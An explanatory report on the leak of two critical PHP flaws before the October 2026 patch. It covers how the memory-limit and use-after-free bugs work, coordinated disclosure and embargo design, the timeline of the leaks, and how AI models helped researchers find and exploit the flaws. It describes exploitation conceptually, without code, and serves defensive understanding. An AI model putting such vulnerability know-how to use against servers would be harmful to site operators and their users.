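# The leak of PHP's critical vulnerabilities before the October 2026 patch

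## PHP, the two flaws and how a fix is kept secret until release

On 20 October 2026, details of two critical security flaws in the programming language PHP, together called PHP2Shell, began to spread online about a day before the fix came out. The security firm Calif, OpenAI and the cloud-security company Wiz had reported the flaws privately in August, and software makers, hosting companies and governments had been preparing for a joint release. The flaws' catalogue numbers started circulating at around 15:00 UTC, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. Chainguard, a company that packages open-source software, published repaired copies of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. The PHP project released the fix at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, a day earlier than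 first planned.

### What PHP does on a web server

A WordPress site usually builds a page when someone opens it. A web server program such as Apache takes the request and passes it to PHP, which runs the site's script. The script looks up the article and its comments in a database and assembles the page, and the web server sends it to the visitor's browser.

A busy server keeps several PHP processes, called workers, running at once, and each worker handles one request after another. Between requests, PHP has to clear everything that belonged to the last visitor. Site operators can connect PHP to the web server in several ways. With mod_php, Apache loads PHP into its own processes. With PHP-FPM, PHP runs as a separate pool of workers, and the web server forwards requests to it.

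Most coverage of the flaws said PHP runs 70% of the web. The figure comes from W3Techs, which surveys the software websites use. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports it as approximately 69.7% of the websites whose server-side language W3Techs can identify. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), from Wiz, omits that qualifier and refers to 70% of all websites in the world, while its headline says 70% of the internet. The survey supports neither claim, because it leaves out sites whose language W3Techs can't identify and counts websites rather than servers or visits. A little-read blog therefore counts as much as Wikipedia, which also runs on PHP.

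In another respect the figure is too low, because it leaves out PHP built into other products. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes the public record of one of the flaws, and its list of affected products includes the operating system of Palo Alto Networks firewalls and several Siemens energy products.

### How the flaws work

PHP is written in C, a language in which programmers must keep track of what each part of memory contains. If they make a mistake, the program can treat outside data as its own, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes make the program run code the attacker chose. Doing this to someone else's server over the network is called remote code execution. Tzadik and colleagues trace both flaws to how PHP handled requests cut short by a fatal error.

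One of them, CVE-2026-109618, concerns the memory limit. PHP caps the memory that a single request may use, by default at 128 megabytes, so that one runaway script cannot take the whole server down. Before the fix, when a request hit the cap, PHP immediately stopped what it was doing and jumped to the clean-up that ends every request. This was usually harmless, but it could interrupt PHP while it was setting up a new internal record, after it had reserved the space and made the record reachable but before it had filled it in. The record then held whatever bytes were already in that memory. The clean-up treated those bytes as valid, which could corrupt memory and, in the worst case, give an attacker control. According to the vulnerability record that CIRCL carries, several ways of running PHP out of memory trigger this condition consistently.

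The fix turns the memory cap into a soft limit. When a request exceeds it, PHP records this, lets the current C function finish, and ends the request at the next safe point. Exceeding a second, higher limit kills the worker immediately. Under the old behaviour, any C function that allocates memory might have left something half-finished, so the change touches 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

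CVE-2026-109619 is a use-after-free, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already freed. When a fatal error stops a PHP worker at a bad point in a request, PHP frees the memory that the request was using, but a pointer to that memory (its stored address) survives in the worker. When another request reaches the same worker, PHP follows the old pointer before its normal start-up routine has reset it. By then the memory may hold something else. Often the worker just crashes, but an attacker who can influence what is now at that address may be able to do more.

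The patch was less complete than Tzadik and colleagues claimed on release day, when they wrote that it fixed the problem at its core and eliminated all variants. Two days later Volker Dusch, who works on security at the PHP Foundation, told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the faulty pattern could occur in many places and that missing one would mean another release. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. These flaws were narrower. The security team wrote in its advance notice, in PHP's *News Archive* (2026), that the critical ones needed non-default configuration or uncommon setups.

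### What researchers demonstrated

The worst case was Apache with mod_php, where researchers used the memory-limit flaw to achieve full remote code execution with PHP's default settings. The attacker needed no account on the site, and the attack worked before any of the site's own code had run, so keeping WordPress and all its plugins up to date did not protect against it.

Accounts differ on whether researchers had a working exploit for PHP-FPM. The PHP Foundation reported that they had confirmed remote code execution there too, through code paths in the application. Daubois, who helps the PHP security team handle reports, wrote on the same day that the reporters' analysis of the source code put PHP-FPM in scope, but that they had no complete exploit for it. Both may be right if Daubois meant the attack that runs before the site's own code and the Foundation meant an attack that goes through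 that code. In that case, the danger to a PHP-FPM site depended on which application it ran, though neither Daubois nor the Foundation said so explicitly.

The evidence for the stale pointer is more limited. The Foundation says that researchers confirmed the use-after-free and a worker crash, and that the reporter took over one real-world application on Apache with mod_php.

Wiz's own list of demonstrations is longer. Tzadik and colleagues ran code without logging in on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three widely used systems for building websites. They also read the memory of PHP workers remotely, regardless of which application was running. That memory can contain other visitors' passwords and access tokens. It's hard to tell which flaw made each demonstration possible, because Wiz and PHP group the bugs differently under the two CVE numbers. For example, Wiz's table lists a bug in the upload-progress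 feature under CVE-2026-109618, while PHP's advisory covers that feature under CVE-2026-109619. Where the two conflict, PHP's numbering is the one to follow, since the PHP project wrote the official records.

PHP's records list versions 8.2 to 8.5, the ones the project still supported in October 2026. But Tzadik and colleagues found at least one of the bugs in releases going back to PHP 5.4, which came out in 2012. Daubois found the same emergency jump in the source code of PHP 5.3, but had seen no working exploit against versions that old.

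### What the catalogue number and the score mean

A CVE identifier is a flaw's number in a public catalogue. Maintainers can reserve one long before they publish anything about the flaw, so that everyone working on the fix has a common name for it. The number contains no technical details, but it reveals that a flaw exists and gives people something to search for, which is why, as Poireault notes, the two PHP numbers were supposed to stay secret until the patches were out. The full record for the memory-limit flaw went up at 14:17 on 21 October, minutes after the release.

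These records can mislead readers about older versions of PHP. The PHP project's entry for CVE-2026-109618, which CIRCL republishes, marks every version outside the listed ranges as "unaffected" by default. A scanner that relied on this default would pass a server running PHP 7.4 as safe, although PHP's security team wrote a fix for 7.4.

CVSS is a standard scale of severity from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much control a successful attack gives. A formula turns the answers into a number, and a score of 9.0 or higher is critical. PHP rated both flaws 9.2 under version 4.0 of the scale. The rumours of 20 October put them at 10.0, but the difference mattered little in practice because an operator should respond immediately to either score. CVSS does not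 measure how many systems have the flaw or how likely an attack is. The same score also covers both a mod_php site that anyone could take over and a PHP-FPM site where the attacker first had to find a way through the application.

### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can simply publish it. There is a case for doing so, because the owners of affected systems then learn of the danger at once. Here they could have done little with the knowledge. PHP's developers could offer settings that blocked some paths of attack, but no complete protection short of an update, and in August there was no update. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, which goes roughly like this:

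1. The finder tells the people who maintain the software, and nobody else.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw, reserve a CVE identifier, and write and test a fix.
3. They pass the fix in advance to the organisations that will have to deliver it. Those organisations accept an embargo: they keep the flaw and the fix secret until a set time.
4. Everyone in the circle prepares for a common release time. The maintainers may announce the time in public, without details, so that site operators can keep staff on hand.
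5. At that time the fix, the installable packages, the advisory and the CVE record all come out together.

PHP's public notice for step 4 gave the date and hour of the release, the number of flaws and their score in a few lines. PHP reserved the right to release earlier if details leaked or attacks began. Auditors also withhold details. The French security firm Quarkslab examined PHP's source code in 2024, and its report, *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025), omitted the details of security issues until PHP's developers had applied the fixes.

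The difficult decision is whom to tell at step 3. Each organisation told early can protect more people on release day, but it could also leak the information. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the rules for this that OpenAI, which had helped to run the PHP embargo, proposed afterwards. Maintainers would choose the early recipients by what each one protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient would get only what its job requires, so one company might get a few signs of attack to look for in its logs and another a working proof of concept. OpenAI conceded that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and it asked maintainers and operators how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

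An embargo also cannot stop an outsider from finding the flaw independently, however carefully its recipients are chosen. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day in August, and Wiz followed within two weeks.

### From source code to an updated server

The advance notice exists because the PHP project doesn't build the copies of PHP that most servers run, so it can't update them directly as a browser maker can update its users. A PHP release consists of source code that someone still has to configure and compile, plus ready-made programs for Windows only, as PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.5.8* shows for an earlier version. Most web servers run Linux, and their operators get PHP from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or as a container image, a ready-made bundle from which a server starts.

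Dusch told Barnes that the fix has to pass down this chain, through the Linux distributors, the official images on Docker Hub (a public library of container images) and the images that others build on top of those. For example, if a web agency built a small shop's site on the official image, that image's maintainers have to rebuild it with the new PHP, the agency has to rebuild its own image on top, and the shop's host has to restart the site from the result. If any of them is asleep or on holiday, the shop stays vulnerable.

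Besides compiling PHP, many distributors keep customers on an older version for years and adapt each fix to it, which is called backporting. This change touches 390 files, so backporting it must have taken a while. The PHP project had stopped issuing fixes for version 8.1 and earlier. Because these flaws were so severe, the security team still wrote minimal backports for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but only as source code, for people who compile PHP themselves or have no vendor to turn to.

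The site operator is last in the chain. Drupal's *Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)* (2026) reminded site owners that they are responsible for the security of their hosting platform. Many were not well placed to take this on. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the package and how to tell that it had arrived. The last is harder than it sounds because a backported fix often leaves the old version number in place.

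### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A distributor that finishes before the others could protect its own users sooner by publishing immediately, but publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. PHP's source code is public, so anyone can compare the new version with the old one and see which lines changed. Much of this 390-file change is incidental, but the central part, which removes the emergency jump when memory runs out, takes up only a few lines.

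Publishing only the compiled program does little to hide a fix. Security researchers have tools that compare two compiled programs function by function and turn the parts that differ back into readable code. With PHP, they would also have the old source code as a guide. A skilled reader could therefore learn much of what the patch would show from a patched package or container image. If one distributor publishes first, it protects its own users but exposes everyone else's, so an embargo sets a single release time for all distributors.

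An expert used to need days or weeks to read a patch and build a working attack from it, and many operators updated within that time. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster, but he gave no figures. Tzadik and colleagues report that, with the best AI models, they developed working exploits and adapted them to several applications in hours, although each target needed a chain of several flaws fitted to its own memory layout. This is a security company's account of its own work, and its researchers already understood the bugs, so it doesn't show how long someone with only the patch would need.

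Calif's experience suggests that an outsider who saw the fix could soon work out the flaws. The firm said it had used only generally available models and no special tooling, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model (Constantin, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*). Attackers could use the same kind of models, but most of them didn't know where in PHP to look, and a published fix would show them.

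## From the first warning in 2024 to a planned release date

In 2024, PHP's developers noticed the memory-limit problem, which was roughly where one of the two flaws lay. They drew up several fixes but couldn't agree on one. The fix became urgent only in August 2026, when Calif showed them a working exploit.

### The 2024 audit

In 2024 PHP went through its first external security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) organised it, and Quarkslab spent two months on the work. Because the budget was limited, Quarkslab examined only the most critical parts of PHP's source code. The auditors found 27 issues, 17 of which affected security, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*. Three of the 17 were high-severity.

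According to the PHP Foundation, a core developer under contract to it found the first signs of the memory-limit problem while fixing one of the issues on Quarkslab's list. Calif instead says in its write-up, *php2shell* (2026), that the auditors rediscovered the problem and that PHP left it alone because nobody had proved that an attacker could use it. The Foundation's version is more likely to be right, because its own contractor made the discovery and because it announced in April 2025 that PHP's developers had addressed every issue in the audit. That announcement would have been false if the memory-limit problem had been one of those issues.

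Calif had reason to call it a rediscovery. In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found the first PHP vulnerability that let a remote attacker exploit the memory limit. He didn't publish his exploit because he thought doing so was too dangerous. Two security companies, CORE and Immunity, later built private exploits. In 2020 someone reported to PHP that very long variables could exhaust memory and leave temporary files behind. The report looked harmless and drew little attention.

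The developers who saw the problem in 2024 could imagine an attack but found no concrete way to carry one out, so they gave priority to bugs with a clear impact. With hindsight, Esser's work was a reason to take the theory more seriously, because researchers had already broken into PHP through the same limit. But his bug was separate, and knowing about it wasn't enough to exploit the new problem.

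### Why the fix stalled

The security team developed several competing fixes, each with a serious drawback. Some would have broken backward compatibility, so websites that worked before the update might have failed after it. A fix could also stop attackers from running code but give them a new way to knock a site offline. Other approaches required changes to many third-party extensions, which are add-ons, usually written in C, that work directly with PHP's internals. People outside the project maintain these extensions, and the team saw no way to get them all to change their code together.

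In *A structural failure*, Constantin (2026) describes three fixes, each with one drawback, and says thousands of extensions are affected. The Foundation wrote only of "several" approaches and "many" extensions, and didn't describe the designs.

With the soft limit that PHP finally released, the team accepted higher memory use and some loss of availability in return for ending the corruption. With the default settings, a request can now use up to 256 megabytes instead of 128. The owner of a server with 20 workers might have set aside about 2.5 gigabytes for them, and in the worst case they could now need 5. PHP still kills a worker that runs out of memory, so Daubois advises sites that accept form uploads to restrict them at the web server as well.

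In 2024 and 2025 the team was unwilling to accept a drawback of this kind. It worked by consensus, so a few doubters could hold up a decision, and there were good reasons to doubt every option. According to the Foundation, members feared the consequences of shipping the wrong fix. Shipping nothing seemed safer because nobody knew of a way to exploit the bug. The few people who understood this part of the engine also had many other duties, and work on the fix stopped and restarted for months.

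There was no deadline to force a decision either. Outside researchers who report a flaw often tell the maintainers when they will publish it, commonly after 90 days, but here the finder worked for the project.

The developers worked on the problem repeatedly, so Greig (2026) is too harsh on them in writing, in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, that officials took no action in 2024. For site owners, the result was the same as if nothing had been done, because no fix reached them until October 2026.

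### The Foundation's verdict and its changes

The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both how the security team made decisions and the team's lack of resources. The Foundation raises money for PHP, so it has an interest in stressing the lack of resources, though not in admitting problems with decisions. But there is independent evidence that resources were short. After Calif's report, everyone at the Foundation who worked on security made the fix their top priority, and they still needed ten weeks, with people eventually working through weekends and around the clock. A majority vote in 2024 would have settled which fix to write, but the same few people would still have had to find time to write it.

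The security team has begun changing its rules so that a majority can decide and members have more reason to compromise. On release day, the Foundation said this work was unfinished.

The PHP Foundation had already started hiring. In May 2026 it announced an Ecosystem Security Team, with money from Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software. The grant paid for one full-time post for six months, and the Foundation's board gave the post to Dusch. Part of his job was to act as an intermediary between researchers and maintainers in urgent cases. Daubois joined in July to help the security team with incoming reports. Scherzer joined temporarily in September to work through bugs that don't count as vulnerabilities but whose repair makes PHP sturdier (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*).

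The Foundation hired Dusch and Daubois in response to a flood of reports, not PHP2Shell. Both had arrived before Calif reported anything. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that AI tools have made security reports much easier to write. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports that were duplicates, didn't reproduce or weren't vulnerabilities, but it still had a backlog. New staff who sort reports give the engine's specialists more time for difficult repairs, and time was one of the two things missing in 2024.

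They don't remove the other obstacle, because the security team is separate from the Foundation and makes its own decisions. The Foundation says its leadership would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose fix is stuck on hard trade-offs. That should help, since the leadership can find money and people and press for a decision. No comparable deadlock has tested this yet.

The funding is also short-term. If Dusch started when the Foundation announced his post, the six months ended in November 2026, a few weeks after the release. Daubois asked readers for sponsorship three times in an article published a week before the release. Dusch later made the same appeal, and the Foundation said that several people could not have worked on the fix full time without its funding.

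On 3 November 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that promotes the security of open-source software, published *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call*, in which Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer drew lessons for governments. They proposed that governments pay for audits and also for the expertise, testing, decisions and maintenance needed to resolve what the auditors find. They also wanted this funding to come with responsibility for installing fixes. Product vendors should make updates easy by default, and public institutions should install them on their own systems.

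PHP's history supports the first proposal well. A German agency paid for an audit, which led to the discovery of a critical flaw that then went unrepaired for two years. OpenSSF isn't neutral, since it helps manage the grant programme behind Dusch's post. More money wouldn't have ended a deadlock over which fix to choose unless it had come with someone with the authority to choose.

### How three teams found the same problem

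Patch the Planet is an OpenAI programme that brings together security researchers, maintainers and incident responders to fix critical flaws in open-source software. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the programme also gives projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. According to Constantin, OpenAI funded Calif's audit of PHP through the programme.

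The participants disagree about who brought PHP into it. The Foundation says it did. Calif says that OpenAI invited it, that PHP stood out as a target, and that Esser then put the firm in touch with Dusch, who accepted an invitation to take part.

The table's dates for the audit and the reports come from the Foundation, the date of Calif's discovery comes from Calif, and the dates for the advisory and the fix come from Daubois.

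| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 1 August | Calif finds its first way to exploit the memory limit |
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaw; OpenAI independently reports the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 27 August | The private advisory for the memory-limit flaw opens |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack |
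| 25 September | PHP's developers submit a proposed fix |
| 18 October | They complete the final version |

Calif already knew PHP well. In May, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) had described another memory bug and announced that Esser was joining the firm. Even so, Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. A few days into the audit, it found its first bug by asking questions based on Esser's earlier findings. That bug allowed an attack on WordPress. The team kept looking for better variants and found two more, which it says led to reliable exploits against mod_php and PHP-FPM. The claim about PHP-FPM supports the Foundation's account over that of Daubois, who knew of no complete exploit there.

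Ryan A. reported the flaw on 11 August. Barnes reports that Calif had emailed Dusch to ask for an urgent meeting and had a minimal exploit running in a container. Once the security team saw it, everyone agreed that the flaw was real. The team had known about the underlying bug for two years, but Calif added proof that someone could exploit it. After that, there was no longer a case for waiting for a fix without drawbacks.

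### What the AI models did and what people did

Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, which belongs to Google, used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own Wiz Atlas. The companies describe the models' role differently. Tzadik and colleagues write that the attack required a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could do, and that AI made it practical. OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif put more weight on its knowledge of PHP's history and said that no model can yet find every bug from simple prompts. Each company's view fits its commercial interests, since OpenAI and Google sell models and Calif sells its researchers' skill.

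There is evidence for both sides. Earlier in 2026, the Foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was then the strongest at security work. The Foundation doesn't credit that scan with finding an exploit for the memory-limit problem. If such a strong model missed it, then the researchers' instructions about where to look mattered a great deal, as Calif says.

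But OpenAI and Wiz found the same root cause without Esser on their teams. The Foundation calls OpenAI's discovery independent, though it may not have been entirely separate, since OpenAI ran the programme that Calif was working in. Wiz's discovery is less open to that doubt. PHP's own developers knew about the bug in 2024 and still couldn't build an attack from it. Two years later, three teams with better models did so within weeks. Expertise probably shortened Calif's search, while the models did much of the work of turning a known kind of bug into an exploit.

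Dusch credited the fix to three developers, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, who spent days and nights working in PHP's C code. The acknowledgements for the 2024 audit include Ilija Tovilo, Arnaud Le Blanc and Jakub Zelenka, almost certainly the same three people. PHP therefore depended on a very small group both when the problem was first noticed and when it was finally repaired.

PHP's security team also uses AI to check whether a reported attack works and to group reports that share a cause. Daubois says a person still decides every case, sets the severity and writes or reviews every patch. OpenAI said the work took two months because the engine needed major changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. OpenAI later proposed a process that includes having AI models attack a finished patch to find ways around it and related bugs.

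### Preparing the release in secret

While the developers worked on the fix, other people prepared to deliver it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition that OpenAI led for two months, with PHP's maintainers in charge of the fix and the release. The parties divided up the outside contacts:

- The PHP side dealt with the distributors and helped to coordinate the backports for unsupported versions.
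- It worked with Cloudflare and other makers of web application firewalls, which are filters in front of a website that block requests resembling known attacks. They could have rules ready before release day to protect sites that didn't update at once.
- OpenAI and Wiz approached the large cloud hosts, where the PHP team had no direct contacts.
- OpenAI and its partners informed governments. In the United States they went to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

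Nearly 100 vendors were reportedly under the embargo. Tzadik and colleagues thank nine companies by name for preparing protections, including Akamai, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com), and say there were many others. At least three organisations were contacting outsiders, so each may have struggled to keep track of everyone who knew.

PHP could reserve the two CVE identifiers itself because it has assigned its own since 2019. Projects that rely on GitHub for theirs can wait weeks.

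The participants haven't published a date for each invitation, but the five-stage process that OpenAI drew from the experience suggests a likely order. According to Zorz's summary, organisations that need a head start, such as distributors with old versions to repair, join first, followed by governments. Once the fix and the release plan are settled, the maintainers bring in more distributors, hosts and operators. This is a plan for future cases, however, and the PHP response may have been less orderly.

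The final version of the fix dates from Sunday, 18 October. Distributors may have worked with drafts before then, but nobody had the finished code more than four days before the planned release.

### The original release date

PHP had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October, probably at 15:00 UTC. The Foundation writes that the coordinated disclosure went well until two days before the target date, and then describes the leak on Tuesday 20 October. Constantin says that PHP moved the release from 22 to 21 October, and Greig and Daubois write that it moved by one day.

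The planned release time comes from watchTowr, a security firm that posted about the flaws on 20 October. Daubois quotes its complaint that everyone was supposed to wait "until Thursday at 11am ET", which is 15:00 UTC. If that time is correct, PHP brought the release forward by 25 hours.

Some press reports mistakenly treat 21 October as the original plan. Poireault, for example, wrote that the flaws leaked one day before their scheduled disclosure. PHP's first public notice appeared on 20 October, after the leak had begun, and gave the new date, so anyone outside the embargo who read it would have assumed that 21 October was the original plan.

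### The risk of telling a hundred parties

A simple calculation shows why large embargoes are fragile. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often organisations leak.

Suppose that 100 parties know a secret and that each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. In general, with *n* parties and a chance *p* for each, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

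If each party's chance of leaking is 0.1%, the total chance falls to about 10%. Telling only ten parties, each with a 1% chance, gives about the same total. Cutting the group to a tenth of its size therefore reduces the risk about as much as making every member ten times less likely to leak, and it is probably easier to arrange.

The calculation also suggests how such groups become large. When 99 parties already know, adding another with a 1% chance of leaking raises the total risk by less than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who considers the invitations one at a time will find nearly all of them worthwhile, yet the group can still end up more likely than not to leak.

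The chance of a leak also depends on how long each party has to keep the secret. Calif's report came 72 days before the planned release. If the 1% applies to a party that knows for the whole period, and the risk grows evenly with time, then telling ten parties at the start and the other 90 four days before the release lowers the chance of a leak from 63% to about 14%. This is a strong argument for telling most parties late, although many of them couldn't prepare a large fix in four days.

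Real parties differ from the ones in this example. A cloud company may have to tell dozens of its staff, while a small distributor may tell one person. The risk of a leak probably also rises towards the end, as more people inside each organisation start work. Leaks also aren't independent, because once a secret is partly out, others have less reason to keep quiet.

Early notice risks a leak, but it can also shorten the time users are exposed. Suppose that a distributor needs two days to adapt and test the fix. If it hears about the flaw only on release day, its users will be exposed for two days while anyone can study the patch. If it hears early, they can update within the first hour. Wide notice can therefore be the better choice even when a leak is likely, as long as attackers learn less from the leak than they would from the published patch. A rumour that PHP has a serious flaw, for example,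 does far less harm than a leaked copy of the fix.

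## The leaks of 20 October

Details of the vulnerabilities leaked bit by bit over the afternoon and evening of 20 October, while distributors were still packaging the fix. The table lists events up to the release, with times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin to circulate on social media and forums, including Hacker News |
| 16:39 | Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, picks up the Hacker News post on Mastodon |
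| 18:27 | The security firm watchTowr confirms on X that a disclosure of both flaws is coming |
| 19:45 | Beaumont lists the likely version numbers of the fixed releases |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake and later deletes it |
| About 23:00 | Providers of critical infrastructure receive mitigation advice, which may also leak |
| 23:18 | Another account posts a copy of Calif's video on X |
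| Before midnight | PHP publishes its first notice, giving a release time of 14:00 the next day |
| 21 October, 00:31 | A post about supposed exploits appears on X |
| 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images containing the fix |
| About 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| 14:17 | The full CVE record for the memory-limit flaw goes public |

The rounded times for the leaks and the time for Chainguard's images come from the PHP Foundation. The times for posts on X and Mastodon come from the post IDs, which encode the time of posting. The release time of around 14:00 comes from The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum. The last entry comes from the record that CIRCL republishes.

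Some accounts start the leak a day earlier, on Monday 19 October. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports a LinkedIn post by Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, saying that news began to get out on Monday and Tuesday. Greig, writing on Wednesday, also dates the first rumours to Monday, but he probably counted back from the wrong day. He was summarising the Foundation, which had written that everything went well until two days before the *target date*, meaning Tuesday. Lorenc's date is harder to dismiss because he was inside the disclosure group. People in the security industry may well have been talking on Monday, before anyone posted the identifiers.

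### The Hacker News post

On 20 October a user called petecooper posted the two CVE identifiers on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. Poireault reports that petecooper wrote that both flaws had the maximum severity score of 10.0, affected PHP as far back as version 5, and could let an attacker run code remotely and take over a server. petecooper gave 22 October as the disclosure date. Beaumont picked up the post on Mastodon before it disappeared from the forum.

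Most of this was accurate, including the identifiers and the danger. The range of versions was close, since the faulty code goes back at least to PHP 5.3. The score was wrong; PHP rated both flaws 9.2.

The release date petecooper posted was correct at the time, although Poireault counts it as a mistake. Constantin reports that the Foundation complained that the identifiers had circulated with the wrong release time. The Foundation may have meant the hour rather than the date, or it may have been referring to other people's posts.

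No technical details came out at this stage, according to Constantin, but attackers now knew that the flaws were in PHP itself, not in WordPress or a plugin. The reference to PHP 5, first released in 2004, also suggested that the faulty code was old, so someone searching for it could skip most of what PHP's developers had added since.

Chainguard's experience suggests that even a vaguer hint could be enough to find the flaw. By Lorenc's account, one of the original researchers told the company on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the issue itself with its own tooling and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details on Saturday. If Lorenc is right, his staff started with less information than petecooper made public four days later.

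Lorenc's story calls for some caution. He told it to defend his decision to publish early, which looks better if the bug was easy to find. He also says that some of Chainguard's findings matched the original report, so the search presumably turned up other things too. Chainguard could check its findings against the report the next day, but an attacker would have had to work out which ones mattered without it. A basic prompt also doesn't always work, since the Foundation doesn't credit its own AI scan earlier in the year with finding an exploit for this problem. The first leak therefore didn't give attackers an exploit, but it gave capable ones a good reason to search PHP that night.

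The post gave defenders an early warning. Hosting companies that took it seriously could list their PHP servers and schedule staff for Thursday. PHP had meant to warn site operators itself, and the Foundation says it brought its announcement forward once the rumours began. Much of what petecooper posted would soon have been public anyway, but the timing was a problem because PHP had no official notice to point people to and distributors didn't have packages ready.

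The EU's computer emergency response team, CERT-EU, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to prepare to patch immediately. Poireault had reported both warnings by the morning of 21 October.

### watchTowr's confirmation

At first, outsiders had no good way to check the rumour, because two reserved CVE numbers look much the same as two invented ones. Some readers must have dismissed the post.

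watchTowr removed most of the doubt at 18:27 by confirming that both identifiers belonged to a coming disclosure. Its complaint about the broken embargo also gave away the planned hour on Thursday, which told attackers that they had more than 44 hours before the fix.

The confirmation still probably helped defenders more than attackers. An attacker with an AI model can start searching PHP because of a rumour and loses little if it is false, but a company needs stronger evidence before it calls in staff overnight or takes its online shop offline. watchTowr also could not have contained the story by staying silent, because Beaumont's post had already been up for nearly two hours.

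At 19:45, Beaumont added that the fixes would arrive in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35, which he had inferred from PHP's pre-release builds. He was right about all four. Administrators could use these numbers to plan their updates that evening, and the numbers were of no obvious use to attackers.

### Who told petecooper

The original source of the first leak is still unknown, although petecooper has since explained their part in it. They returned to Hacker News to apologise, as reported on 23 October in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. They had wanted to alert people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle, who might otherwise have treated this release as routine. They said they hadn't known about any embargo, and that an unnamed contact had told them there wasn't one. They took full responsibility for the disruption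 to the schedule and the extra work.

Nobody can check this account without hearing from the contact. But it fits petecooper's behaviour, because someone who knew they were breaking a confidence would have been less likely to post under a name they went on using.

The contact may have worked for one of the nearly 100 vendors under the embargo, or may have heard the news from someone who did. There may have been more than one source. Tom's Hardware notes that several users were leaking, and the Foundation refers to forums and social media in general, so petecooper may not have been the first to post the identifiers.

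If petecooper's account is true, the embargo could fail even if nobody who had agreed to it published anything, because someone only had to pass on the news without mentioning the embargo. OpenAI later proposed giving each recipient only the information its job requires, but this kind of leak is hard to prevent that way. Nearly every recipient needs to know roughly what petecooper posted: which software has the problem, how serious it is and when the fix will arrive. The proposal would have done more to limit the leaks that came later in the evening.

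### Calif's video

At around 20:00 Calif, which had first reported the flaw in August, mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. Constantin calls them real targets, which probably means widely used software on Calif's own machines, not other people's live websites. Greig reports that, according to the Foundation, the video also revealed more details about the vulnerabilities. The Foundation hasn't said publicly what those details were.

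Calif deleted the video, but other people had already saved it. A copy was on X by 23:18, and Greig linked to that copy in his article the next day. Deleting the original may have slowed the spread a little.

Before the video, an attacker could have doubted whether anyone had turned the flaws into a reliable attack. Many critical bugs never get that far, and in 2024 PHP's own developers had failed to find a way to do it. The video showed that Calif had succeeded and against which targets, so an imitator could see where to start.

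The Foundation went further and said the copies had "accelerated development" of proofs of concept. This is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Supposed exploits spread that evening, and the post about them that Greig links to appeared four and a half hours after the video. By then the identifiers had been public for more than nine hours, so some people had probably started before they saw any video. The Foundation also says it found no working exploit before the release, so even if the video did speed people up, none of the public attempts the Foundation saw had produced a usable attack by 14:00 the next day.

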